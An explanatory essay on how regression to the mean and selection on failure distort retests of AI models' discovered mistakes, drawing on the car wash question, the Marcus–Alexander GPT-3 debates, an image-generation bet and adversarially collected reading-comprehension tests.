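# Selection effects and regression to the mean in tracking discovered AI failures

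## Why a failure found by searching often shrinks on a second test

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme measured value to lie closer to the average when measured again. A school with the worst exam results in its city one year will usually do a little better the next, even with the same teachers and similar pupils, because the worst result tends to come from a weak school that also had a bad year. The same happens with the mistakes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of what people know about those mistakes comes from searching. A tester asks a model questions, keeps the ones it gets wrong (selection on failure), and later puts the same questions to that model or its successor (a retest). Part of the improvement on a retest comes from the way the tester chose the questions, and would appear even if the model had not changed.

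### Jaggedness, and whether it will last

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder to people. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the term's history from a 2023 paper by the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which used the phrase "jagged technological frontier", to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's use of "jagged intelligence" a year later.

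*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's unevenness relative to human performance, since people are uneven too. For each task, it calculates how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average, caps the extreme values, and takes the standard deviation of the results across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task gets zero, as does one that trails them by the same margin. The paper's worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two successive Google models, the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The puzzle score rose from 41% to 75%, while the mathematics score was already near the top of its scale and had little room to rise. This drop may overstate how much jaggedness is fading,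 because the two tasks illustrate the method well precisely when a model scores high on one and low on the other, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and a gap picked for its width tends to narrow.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner said the gaps in AI's abilities might well persist, though some people argue that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can automate AI research. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much less well for planning an event. Some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a prompt, such as knowing which colleague to ring about an out-of-date form. Some settings involve adversaries, and some tasks are physical. Toner added that AI could still overtake people at most or all things in the end; the claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

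Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, quotes a harsher view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Morris and colleagues also treat jaggedness as a structural property of current designs. Mollick, in *The Shape of AI*, reports Tomas Pueyo's opposing argument that AI ability is growing so fast, while human ability stays the same, that AI will soon surpass humans even where it is weakest. Mollick disagrees, partly because models still could not learn new tasks permanently.

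Examples of AI failures keep changing. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining failures were harder to describe. For example, when Mollick asked the model to make a notoriously hard literature course enjoyable, it built an accurate but joyless website and didn't flag the problem.

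Nobody can settle from first principles whether jaggedness is temporary or lasting, so people argue from examples, mostly failures that somebody found by looking. Jaggedness looks temporary if last year's failures have gone, but lasting if this year's search finds new ones. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, when chatbots kept failing a trick question about a car wash that spread online in early 2026, AI sceptics took the results as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

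Researchers also build such lists. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) made a test of 1,145 questions with the same kind of trap. When a strong model avoided the trap in a question, their software rewrote the question. For each scenario, it kept up to five versions, favouring those that produced the worst failures. The best of twelve models avoided only 54.8% of the traps. Wu and colleagues state that the test exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Retesting such a list requires similar caution because of regression to the mean, a statistical effect known long before computers.

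### Galton's tall parents

The English statistician Francis Galton published the classic case of regression to the mean in 1886. He compared the heights of grown children with the average height of their two parents, after scaling the women's heights up to match the men's. Parents who were well above the average had tall children, but the children were only about two-thirds as far above it. Very short parents had children who were also short, but less so than their parents. This happens with any two measurements that agree imperfectly, and doesn't require a force of heredity pulling each generation towards the middle. The pattern also holds in reverse, with the parents of unusually tall children tending to be closer to the average than their children are.

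For a test, the two measurements are two sittings. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, set out the standard model, which dates from the early twentieth century. An observed score equals a true score plus a random error, where the true score is what the test-taker would average over many repetitions, and the error averages zero and does not depend on the true score. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences, from 0 to 1. The best straight-line guess at a true score is then:

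expected true value = mean + reliability × (observed value − mean)

When a test's reliability is 1, the best guess for a model's next score is its observed score; when reliability is 0, the observed score carries no information, and the best guess for every model is the mean. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses the example of a reliability of 0.7, where 30% of the variation in scores is noise, so picking the top-scoring model partly selects for good luck. Picking the lowest-scoring model likewise partly selects for bad luck. If models average 60 points on a test with that reliability and one of them scores 40, the formula predicts 60 + 0.7 × (40 − 60), or 46, on its next attempt, a six-point gain even though the model has not improved.

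### From scores to single questions

A list of failures consists of single questions that a model got wrong, with each answer scored as one (right) or zero (wrong). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Each question has a success probability p, the share of runs on which the model would answer it correctly, and p varies between questions.

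Write E[p] for the average of p over all the items and E[p²] for the average of its square. The chance that an item fails once and then succeeds is (1 − p) × p, which is p − p², and over all the items this averages E[p] − E[p²]. The chance that an item fails the first time averages 1 − E[p]. Dividing one by the other gives the expected success rate on a retest after one failure:

(E[p] − E[p²]) / (1 − E[p])

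The earlier formula gives the same number when the observed value is 0 and the reliability is that of a single run. That number is zero only if every p is exactly 0 or 1, meaning that repeated runs of the same test always give the same result.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 items. It has a 98% chance of answering each of 850 items correctly, a 60% chance on each of another 100, and a 5% chance on each of the remaining 50. The tester runs the test twice without changing the model between runs.

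| Success probability | Items | Fail on the first run | Fail, then succeed | Succeed, then fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 850 | 17.0 | 16.66 | 16.66 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40.0 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| All | 1,000 | 104.5 | 43.04 | 43.04 |

The first pass yields about 104.5 failures, and about 43 of them, or 41%, succeed on the retest. The formula gives the same rate, since E[p] is 0.8955 and E[p²] is about 0.8525, which makes the expected rate 0.0430 / 0.1045. The reliability of a single run here is 0.54, and 0.8955 + 0.54 × (0 − 0.8955) also gives 0.41.

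A tester who reruns only the failures sees their success rate rise from zero to 41%, and could easily report that the developer had fixed two-fifths of the known problems. But about 43 items that passed the first time would now fail, so the failure rate for the whole test would still be 10.45%. The tester can't see this without rerunning items that passed. To guard against this mistake, the tester can rerun the failures alongside a comparison set, which is a set of items chosen without regard to whether the model failed them.

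Stricter recording helps a good deal. Suppose the tester runs everything three times and records only the items that fail every time. The list shrinks to about 49 items: 43 from the hard group, 6 from the middle one and practically none from the easy one. About 12% of these succeed on a fourth run. (The straight-line formula, with the reliability of three runs, would say 20%. A straight line is exact for a single pass or fail but only roughly right for a lopsided mix like this one, so with counts it is safer to work from the probabilities.)

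Failures shrink more on a second test when the standard for recording them is looser. A tester who runs every item ten times and records any that fail at least once will list about 305 items, and 70% of them will succeed on the next run. A search by the general public is somewhat similar, since thousands of people try questions and the one who gets a silly answer posts it.

Real models' answers vary enough between runs for this to matter. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 142 everyday questions with a hidden catch, ten times each. The models were right on 84.2% of the runs, but they got only 69.3% of the questions right all ten times. A searcher with ten tries per question would have found at least one failure on 30.7% of the questions, about twice the 15.8% failure rate of a single run.

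### The car wash question, run by run

The car wash question is an example of the same arithmetic. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash one's car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li and colleagues recount that all four chat assistants in the original February 2026 post recommended walking.

Wunderlich (2026), writing for the software company Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the same question once, then ten more times each. On the single run, 11 models were right and 42 were wrong. In the published scores, the 11 that had passed were right on 82 of their next 110 runs (75%), and the 42 that had failed were right on 24 of 420 (6%). Wunderlich concluded that the results "got worse", which is true of the 11 models that had passed, but the success rate over all the models barely changed, from 21% on the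 first run to 20% on the next ten. This test selects models on one question, whereas a list of failures selects questions for one model, but the same formula applies. Both groups moved toward the overall average by about as much as a reliability of 0.7 would predict.

Some of the models that answered correctly on the single run had been lucky. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was right on that run and wrong on all ten that followed. In those ten runs it wrote much the same essay as before, about the energy it takes to produce food for walkers, but reached the opposite conclusion.

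The failures were more consistent than the successes. Of the 42 models that had failed, 32 failed all ten further runs. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times at a distance of 100 metres with no other instructions. The model recommended walking every time. A model with a true success rate of 14% would fail twenty times in a row about one time in twenty, so the true rate was probably lower, and few reruns would have succeeded. Yet the model had the relevant fact, since it corrected itself in 95% of the trials when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked.

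The question is also less trivial for people than it looks. Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 of them to answer it, and 71.5% said drive.

### Failures that repeat, and then vanish in the next model

The wavering in these examples is run noise, which is variation in a model's answers when it gets the same prompt more than once. A tester can measure this noise and largely remove it by running each item many times. Repetition does not reduce model idiosyncrasy, which means errors that are stable within one model but would differ in an equally capable model trained from another random start. Because training begins from random numbers and usually shuffles its examples, two models from the same recipe can get nearly the same overall score and still miss different questions.

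An idiosyncratic failure can occur in twenty out of twenty trials and look like a firm limit of AI, even though it is partly due to one model's particular trained weights. Only testing another model can reveal this. If q is an item's success probability averaged over all the models that the same recipe might have produced, then q replaces p in the earlier formula, and a sister model's expected success rate on an item that the first model failed once is (E[q] − E[q²]) / (1 − E[q]). Averaging over models makes q vary less than p, so this rate is higher than the first model's expected rate on a retest.

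To see how much higher, go back to the 1,000 items and suppose that 25 of the 50 hard ones are hard for every model of that recipe, while the other 25 are quirks of this one. A sister model finds those 25 easy and stumbles on 25 others from the easy group, so that its overall score is identical. It now gets about 62% of the one-pass list right, against 41% for the original model on its own retest. On the strict list of items that failed three times out of three, the sister model gets about 53% right, against 12%. The strict filter, which dealt with most of the run noise, gives hardly any protection here. (The half-and-half split is an assumption for the sake of the example; the true share is something to measure.)

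*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) comes fairly close to measuring this idiosyncrasy. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions to an older and a newer version of each of two small open models, ten times each. For the older Llama model, the reliability of a single run was 0.78, and that of the ten-run average was 0.97. With ten runs, an item the model got wrong every time has an expected success rate of about 1%, so run noise should change almost nothing. But the newer Llama did reliably better on 321 items and reliably worse on 270. These changes mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points. In the Qwen pair, 306 items got reliably better and 254 reliably worse, and the typical change among them was nine answers in ten. Weak items gained and strong ones slipped, but this doesn't show whether the overall spread narrowed. The newer versions were also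 trained differently, so Cacioli's counts include the effects of the developers' deliberate changes as well as idiosyncrasy.

The car wash scores are weak evidence of the same thing, since they don't follow the models' general ability. GPT-5 was right on seven runs out of ten, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were right on none. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a light model from an older generation, was right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

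A failure can also persist on a retest because the retest normally repeats the exact wording. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats sensitivity to wording as close to the centre of the problem, noting that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip performance in ways that are hard to predict. Jo and Wilson found that rewording the questions could shift a model's score on a task by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended driving on only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. But when Li and colleagues measured the probabilities the model assigned to the two words, instead of using its written answer, they found that it preferred driving on all six phrasings they tried. This was because the model had only a weak preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop ten metres away, so the car's small effect was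 enough to tip it towards driving.

### Four reasons a recorded failure may disappear

A model may therefore pass an item listed as a failure because of run noise or model idiosyncrasy, without any gain in ability. It may also pass because of a repair aimed at the published example or a general gain in ability. All four can affect the same list at once. If a successor model passes 62% of the items on a one-pass list like the one above, run noise and idiosyncrasy could account for all of those passes.

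Developers can repair a known failure without acting in bad faith. Once a failure is public, the developer can see it, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a short proof that a developer who knows the exact items and cares about the score does best by working on those items and has no reason to improve on anything else. A failure can also be repaired without anyone intending it, because a viral question fills the web with discussion of its answer, and web text goes into the next round of training. Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated some of their own scores. Mollick describes AI companies concentrating on whatever weakness is holding everything else back, as they did with mathematics. A repair that improves a whole field of tasks is a real gain, unlike one that teaches a model to say "drive" when it sees the words "car wash".

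Researchers can distinguish a patch for one famous question from a broader ability by asking unpublished questions of the same kind. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 newly written scenarios, 16 of which depended, like the car wash question, on something having to be present at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on every run of those 16, while GPT-5.4 did so on 47% of runs and Llama 4 Scout on 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said to drive only 46% of the time. So at least two models had the broader ability, and several others still had the original weakness.

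Even the perfect scores need checking against each scenario's twin, in which a small edit removed the catch and made the easy option correct. Across all 100 twins, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the cautious option 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the human raters. Some of its success on the trick questions may come from a general habit of caution, which would produce correct answers to a published set of them just as well as understanding would.

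## GPT-3's commonsense failures, retested in 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, that its fluent prose hid a poor grasp of reality. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. They gave GPT-3 the openings of everyday stories and printed some of its worst continuations. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drinks it and dies. In another, a lawyer with stained trousers wears a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows the lawyer in.

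Marcus and Davis (2020) published the full record of their tests online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 runs on about 80 prompts, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers. They ran most prompts twice, at different temperature settings. At temperature 0 the model always gives the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, while at 0.7 it chooses partly at random.

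Marcus and Davis first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and kept only those that didn't get a reasonable answer. On GPT-3 itself, 45% of the runs then succeeded. Differences between the game's version and the original may explain some of that gap, but a good part of it is probably regression to the mean. Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress.

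### Six of the failures, tried again

In June 2022 *My Bet*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, described a cycle in which a critic shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model then succeeds, and the critic finds something slightly less trivial. As evidence, Alexander reran six of the failures from the magazine article on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that each failure Marcus lists "gets corrected within a year or two". He claimed that these examples were no evidence for Marcus's view that such models lack real intelligence, but he did not claim to have refuted that view.

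A few days later, Davis and Marcus reran 80 prompts, including the ones that had succeeded, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The six that Alexander chose fared as follows.

| Prompt | 2020, temperature 0 | 2020, temperature 0.7 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Failure | Failure | Right | Flawed |
| Dining table wider than the doorway | Failure | Success | Right | Success |
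| Bathing suit in court | Failure | Failure | Half right | Failure |
| A toy top as a present for Jack | Failure | Failure | Wrong | Failure (other wording) |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner | Failure | Not run | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Success | Failure | Right | Success |

Two of the four clean passes, the dining table and the cigarette, required no improvement, because the 2020 model had already handled both prompts at the other temperature. The magazine article printed only the bad continuation of each, and Alexander worked from the article.

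With half a point for a flawed answer, Davis and Marcus would have scored the six answers at 3.5. Half of the one-point difference from Alexander's score comes from random variation between runs, because the model gave them a worse answer about grape juice than it gave him. The other half comes mostly from grading. The two answers about the bathing suit were nearly the same and shared most of their first fifteen words, though the one Davis and Marcus received added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather.

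### Why the successes need retesting too

Over all 80 prompts, Davis and Marcus counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, but GPT-3 did worse on some prompts, including one about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly continued it with "seven" in 2020, but with "5" in 2022.

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had biased the test by including only old failures, since "he could only detect improvement, not deterioration". A list of failures starts with a score of zero, which can only stay the same or rise. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, losses among the old successes cancelled out all the gains. Davis and Marcus also gave a reason to expect such losses in new models: developers try to raise the average, and nobody was trying to make sure that solved problems stayed solved.

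Their own data show how much this matters. The 45% for 2020 pools two temperatures with very different success rates, so it helps to match the prompts one by one and keep the temperatures apart. (A few prompts changed slightly in wording between the years.)

| 2020 setting | Prompts | Successes in 2020 | Successes in 2022 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 80 | 48 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
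| Temperature 0.7 | 74 | 23 | 37 | 19 | 5 |

In the temperature 0 runs, 9 of the 27 prompts that failed in 2020 succeeded in 2022. Someone who retested only those 27 would report that a third of the problems had disappeared, even though total successes fell from 48 to 40.

But the other row gives Alexander more support than the headline figures do. The 2022 runs were at temperature 0.7, so the 0.7 runs from 2020 are the closer match, and against those the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The improvement that Davis and Marcus reported was "slight" partly because of the pooling. The match is imperfect because the 2020 runs at 0.7 also used a penalty on repeated words, which may have pushed GPT-3 towards its stranger digressions. And because the authors had screened the prompts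 on a close relative of the 2020 model, some prompts probably triggered errors peculiar to that model, which a differently trained successor would tend to avoid.

A change in temperature alone could look like progress. Of the 41 runs that failed at temperature 0.7 in August 2020, 18 had a matching run at temperature 0 that succeeded. A tester who switched from 0.7 to 0 could have reported that 44% of the failures had disappeared, even with the same model in the same month.

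### How little these samples can show

If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the change from 45% to 50% would extend from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. The true uncertainty is larger, because most of the 2020 prompts count twice and several are variations on one story. Four of them are about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse, and GPT-3 failed all four in both years. A tester using fresh prompts would need nearly 1,600 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gain.

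Six prompts are much weaker evidence. Four clean passes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%. In Davis and Marcus's rerun, about a third of the old failures succeeded, whichever 2020 setting is used to count the failures. At that rate, a random six would include four or more passes about 10% of the time. In his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus said that the result on six questions "may have been a fluke". That is possible, but the numbers don't establish it, and the six weren't a random sample, because they came from the failures that two critics had chosen to publish.

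The graders were also parties to the dispute. Alexander graded his own retest, and Davis and Marcus graded theirs on what they called a strict scale. They failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking for a fork. Their standard also seems to have shifted. In 2020 they didn't count it against GPT-3 when it repeated the prompt, but in 2022 they marked one answer as flawed even though it completed the sentence sensibly and then just repeated it. A few such decisions could produce or erase a five-point change. Davis and Marcus published every output in both years, so anyone can grade them again, preferably without knowing which model wrote which.

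### Targeted repair and friendlier wording

A different worry was that OpenAI might have patched the published examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, a March 2022 post on a statistics blog, had discussed a similar suspicion from the economist Gary Smith. Marcus also raised the possibility, noting that nobody outside the company could check because it kept its training data secret.

Alexander had tried to guard against it. Before rerunning the six prompts, he gave the newer GPT-3 nine others that its predecessor GPT-2 had failed in January 2020, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried a similar prompt of his own for each of the nine, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't cheated. This was a sensible check, and stronger than most people made at the time. It is evidence against a patch for one exact sentence, but weaker evidence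 against training on many examples of the same type. With only one extra prompt per failure, luck could also have had a large effect on the results. The check can't measure progress either, because he didn't report how the older model did on the new prompts.

Alexander also reworded some of the prompts that still failed. Given a prompt about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and was fluent in an unnamed language, GPT-3 named Spanish. Alexander argued that this was a reasonable guess, because Americans don't normally tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language instead, GPT-3 answered English. Another prompt asked where keys left in a pub were now, and GPT-3 said they were in a purse. After his first rewording, GPT-3 answered that the keys would be gone the next morning. After his second, which used a plain question-and-answer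 format, it gave the right location.

Rewording a failed prompt is reasonable, because if a model answers correctly once the question is clear, it had the knowledge, and the original failure was partly due to the prompt. But stopping at the first wording that works selects for success. If Alexander had also reworded the prompts that GPT-3 passed, GPT-3 would probably have failed some of the new versions, and GPT-2 might have passed some of the clearer ones. He left the rewordings out of his tally, so they don't inflate his scores. They do make the remaining failures look less serious than they might have if he had applied a fixed set of rewordings to every prompt and both models.

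### GPT-4, and the bet nobody took

The evidence for Alexander's prediction soon became much stronger. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a member of an online forum gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly. Run noise and model idiosyncrasy can't easily explain that result. Even if a new model of unchanged ability passed 62% of its predecessor's failures, as in the worked example of two sister models, it would pass all fifteen less than once in a thousand attempts.

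The remaining explanations are general improvement and repair. By then the prompts had been public for years, and people had discussed the right answers at length. The forum member altered two of the prompts and GPT-4 did just as well, which is further evidence against its having memorised the sentences. Most of the change was probably real, but two altered prompts are too few to show how far it extended.

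In his 2022 reply, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he claimed that the general problems remained. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. His view that particular failures would disappear is compatible with Marcus's view that new ones would be easy to find in the same model.

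Alexander and Marcus disagreed mainly about where the trend would lead. Alexander put a 66% chance on a language model making few or no embarrassing errors of this sort before 2030, perhaps outdoing a ten-year-old. He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that nobody could predict which problems it would solve, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about it.

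A search that continues until it finds failures will find some in any imperfect model, so finding them is little evidence of whether the model has improved. The number of attempts per failure is more informative. Marcus came close to this measure when he allowed that GPT-4 might yield fewer howlers per attempt. Reports of failures seldom include the successful attempts. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, was unusually open about this selection, describing his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioning that he had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

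### A bet scored on the best of ten pictures

The same argument arose over image generators. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 tended to draw the right objects in the wrong relation to each other. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that this would change within three years. Alexander restates the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. There were five prompts, with ten images allowed for each. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail, and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts were solved.

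This rule selects for success, so a failure can look solved when the model still makes it most of the time. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is 52% when p is 7%. Such a model would have a slightly better than even chance of winning the bet, compared with about 0.3% if it had only one image per prompt. The winning picture is better than the model's usual output, so the next picture from the same prompt will probably be worse. This is regression to the mean in the opposite direction from a list of failures, where retests tend to look better.

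Three months into the bet, Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried four models. By his own marking, Google's Imagen had solved three prompts, with robots in place of people because Imagen did not generate images of humans. Another Google model, PARTI, had solved two, and he noted that it got a third right on the eleventh image. Readers protested, and professional graders at Surge, a data-labelling company, judged that Imagen had solved only one of the five prompts. In January 2024, Surge tested two newer models and reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the better one, DALL-E 3, solved two prompts.

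Verdicts continued to depend on the judge and the images. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3, a later version of Google's Imagen, four out of five based on only four images per prompt. Alexander looked at a different set of the model's images and gave it three.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got all five scenes right at the first attempt, so the generous rule no longer affected the result. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won. Five first-try successes out of five imply, with 95% confidence, that the model got pictures like these right more than 55% of the time. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right about the earlier models, which had drawn some prompts correctly "by coincidence".

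Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered the skill. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company can train a model on any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He also reported that the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a basketball on top of a frisbee. Alexander printed a harder prompt that GPT-4o got slightly wrong. Neither wrote new prompts in advance and counted every result, so their examples can't show how often GPT-4o failed on new scenes.

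## Reading questions written to defeat one model, tried on its retrained copies

Neither Alexander nor Marcus could tell how many of GPT-3's failures were specific to the one version OpenAI happened to train. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured this for three much smaller models by retraining each one and testing the copies on questions that people had written to defeat the original.

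The models had to mark the words in a passage that answered a question. BiDAF was the oldest and weakest of them. BERT and RoBERTa, which had first learned from a large body of general text (pretraining), were stronger. All three learned the task from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia articles.

Paid annotators read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then answered the same question. If the two answers overlapped by more than 40% on a measure of shared words, the annotator had failed to beat the model and tried again. The researchers kept only the questions that beat the model, a method known as adversarial collection. Annotators beat BiDAF on 59% of their attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%. This produced a separate set of 12,000 questions for each model, including 1,000 for development and 1,000 for the final test. The researchers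 removed any development or test question for which none of three other people could give the same answer as its writer.

### Ten more copies of each model

Each model scored zero on the questions written to defeat it, because the researchers had removed every question it answered correctly. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the official answer word for word.

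| Model | Original | Copies, development set | Copies, test set | People, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0% | 10.7% | 11.6% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 0% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 58.7% |

The retrained copies were no better than the originals, so the whole rise from zero comes from selection. These models always mark the words they score highest, so the original BERT would have scored zero on every rerun. The selection effect therefore comes from the model's idiosyncrasies, not from variation between runs.

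The experiment probably understates the effect. A copy's answer had to match the official one exactly, whereas 40% overlap had been enough for the original model during collection, so some of the copies' wrong answers would have been accepted under the earlier rule. The researchers also repeated only the last stage of training for BERT and RoBERTa. Each model's copies started from the same pretrained version, so all ten shared any weakness that came from pretraining.

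van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did repeat the pretraining, with ten versions of each of five small language models. Overall accuracy hardly differed between versions, apart from two runs that went wrong in training. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models this small do a lot of guessing, so larger ones would probably agree more.

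### What the copies still got wrong

The retrained copies still failed on 80% to 90% of the questions. Strict marking explains part of this, since people matched the official answer only about 60% of the time. The gap between copies and people is a fairer measure of weakness: 51 points for BiDAF, 45 for BERT and 43 for RoBERTa. The quirks of one training run can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must be weakness that every model from the same recipe shares.

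The content of the questions supports the same conclusion. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each set. The passage stated the answer outright for 57% of ordinary SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those that had beaten BiDAF. The annotators had found that the models had trouble with paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining several facts.

Adding 10,000 of the questions written against BiDAF to its training data also helped little, raising its test score from 11.6% to 14.4%. Doing the same for RoBERTa, with questions written against RoBERTa, raised its score from 16.1% to 34.7%. The weakness was close to permanent in BiDAF, but reading models in general soon overcame it.

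### How much of a successor's gain is real

After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa got 58.2% of the BiDAF questions right (58.2% in the paper's text, 59.8% in its results table), close to the 62.6% that people got right. Bartolo and colleagues concluded that a test built against a weak model risks going out of date.

A retrained copy of BiDAF would have scored 11.6% without any improvement to the model, which leaves about 47 of the 58 points to explain. Some of those points come from training, because this RoBERTa had been trained on thousands of questions written to beat BiDAF. When RoBERTa was trained on SQuAD alone, as BiDAF had been, it scored 48.9%. So about 12 of the 58 points come from retraining alone, about 37 from a better model, and the remaining 9 from training on similar questions.

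This subtraction assumes that a second BiDAF is the right stand-in for a model of unchanged ability. A different design that was no better than BiDAF would probably share fewer of its mistakes than a copy does, and so would pass more than 11.6% of the list. BiDAF beat the annotators about 41% of the time, so if the other model's errors were unrelated to BiDAF's, it would pass about 41% of the questions BiDAF had missed, or somewhat fewer under exact matching. Real models share many errors, so the true allowance for selection lies between 12 and 41 points, and RoBERTa's greater ability could have contributed at most 37 points.

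Ordinary SQuAD questions make a rough comparison set. RoBERTa led BiDAF by only 16.5 points on those (73.2% against 56.7%). The smaller lead doesn't prove that the 37-point lead is inflated, because ordinary questions are easier. Still, anyone who saw only the failure list would have greatly overestimated the gap between the two models on ordinary questions.

### The model that did the filtering comes off worst

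Whether BERT or RoBERTa looks like the better reader depends on which one the researchers used to filter the questions. The two were about equally good on ordinary SQuAD questions, where BERT scored 74.8% and RoBERTa 73.2%. RoBERTa led by seven points on the questions BERT had answered incorrectly, while BERT led by one point on those RoBERTa had answered incorrectly.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined this bias with 18 models. They took four existing tests and used each model in turn to filter out the easy questions, those that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal representation of the text. Filtering with a stronger model generally left a harder test for all the models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80%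 and 90%. Once the strongest model had been used as the filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from filter to filter. Much of this could be noise, because on the hardest versions the scores were so close that a few answers could move a model several places. But when the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

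Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in ANLI, which tests the same sentence task with questions people wrote to defeat particular models. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa, most other models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa scored clearly worse. A model that doesn't know the answers should do no worse than guessing, so RoBERTa's shortfall is a sign that the questions were selected for its errors.

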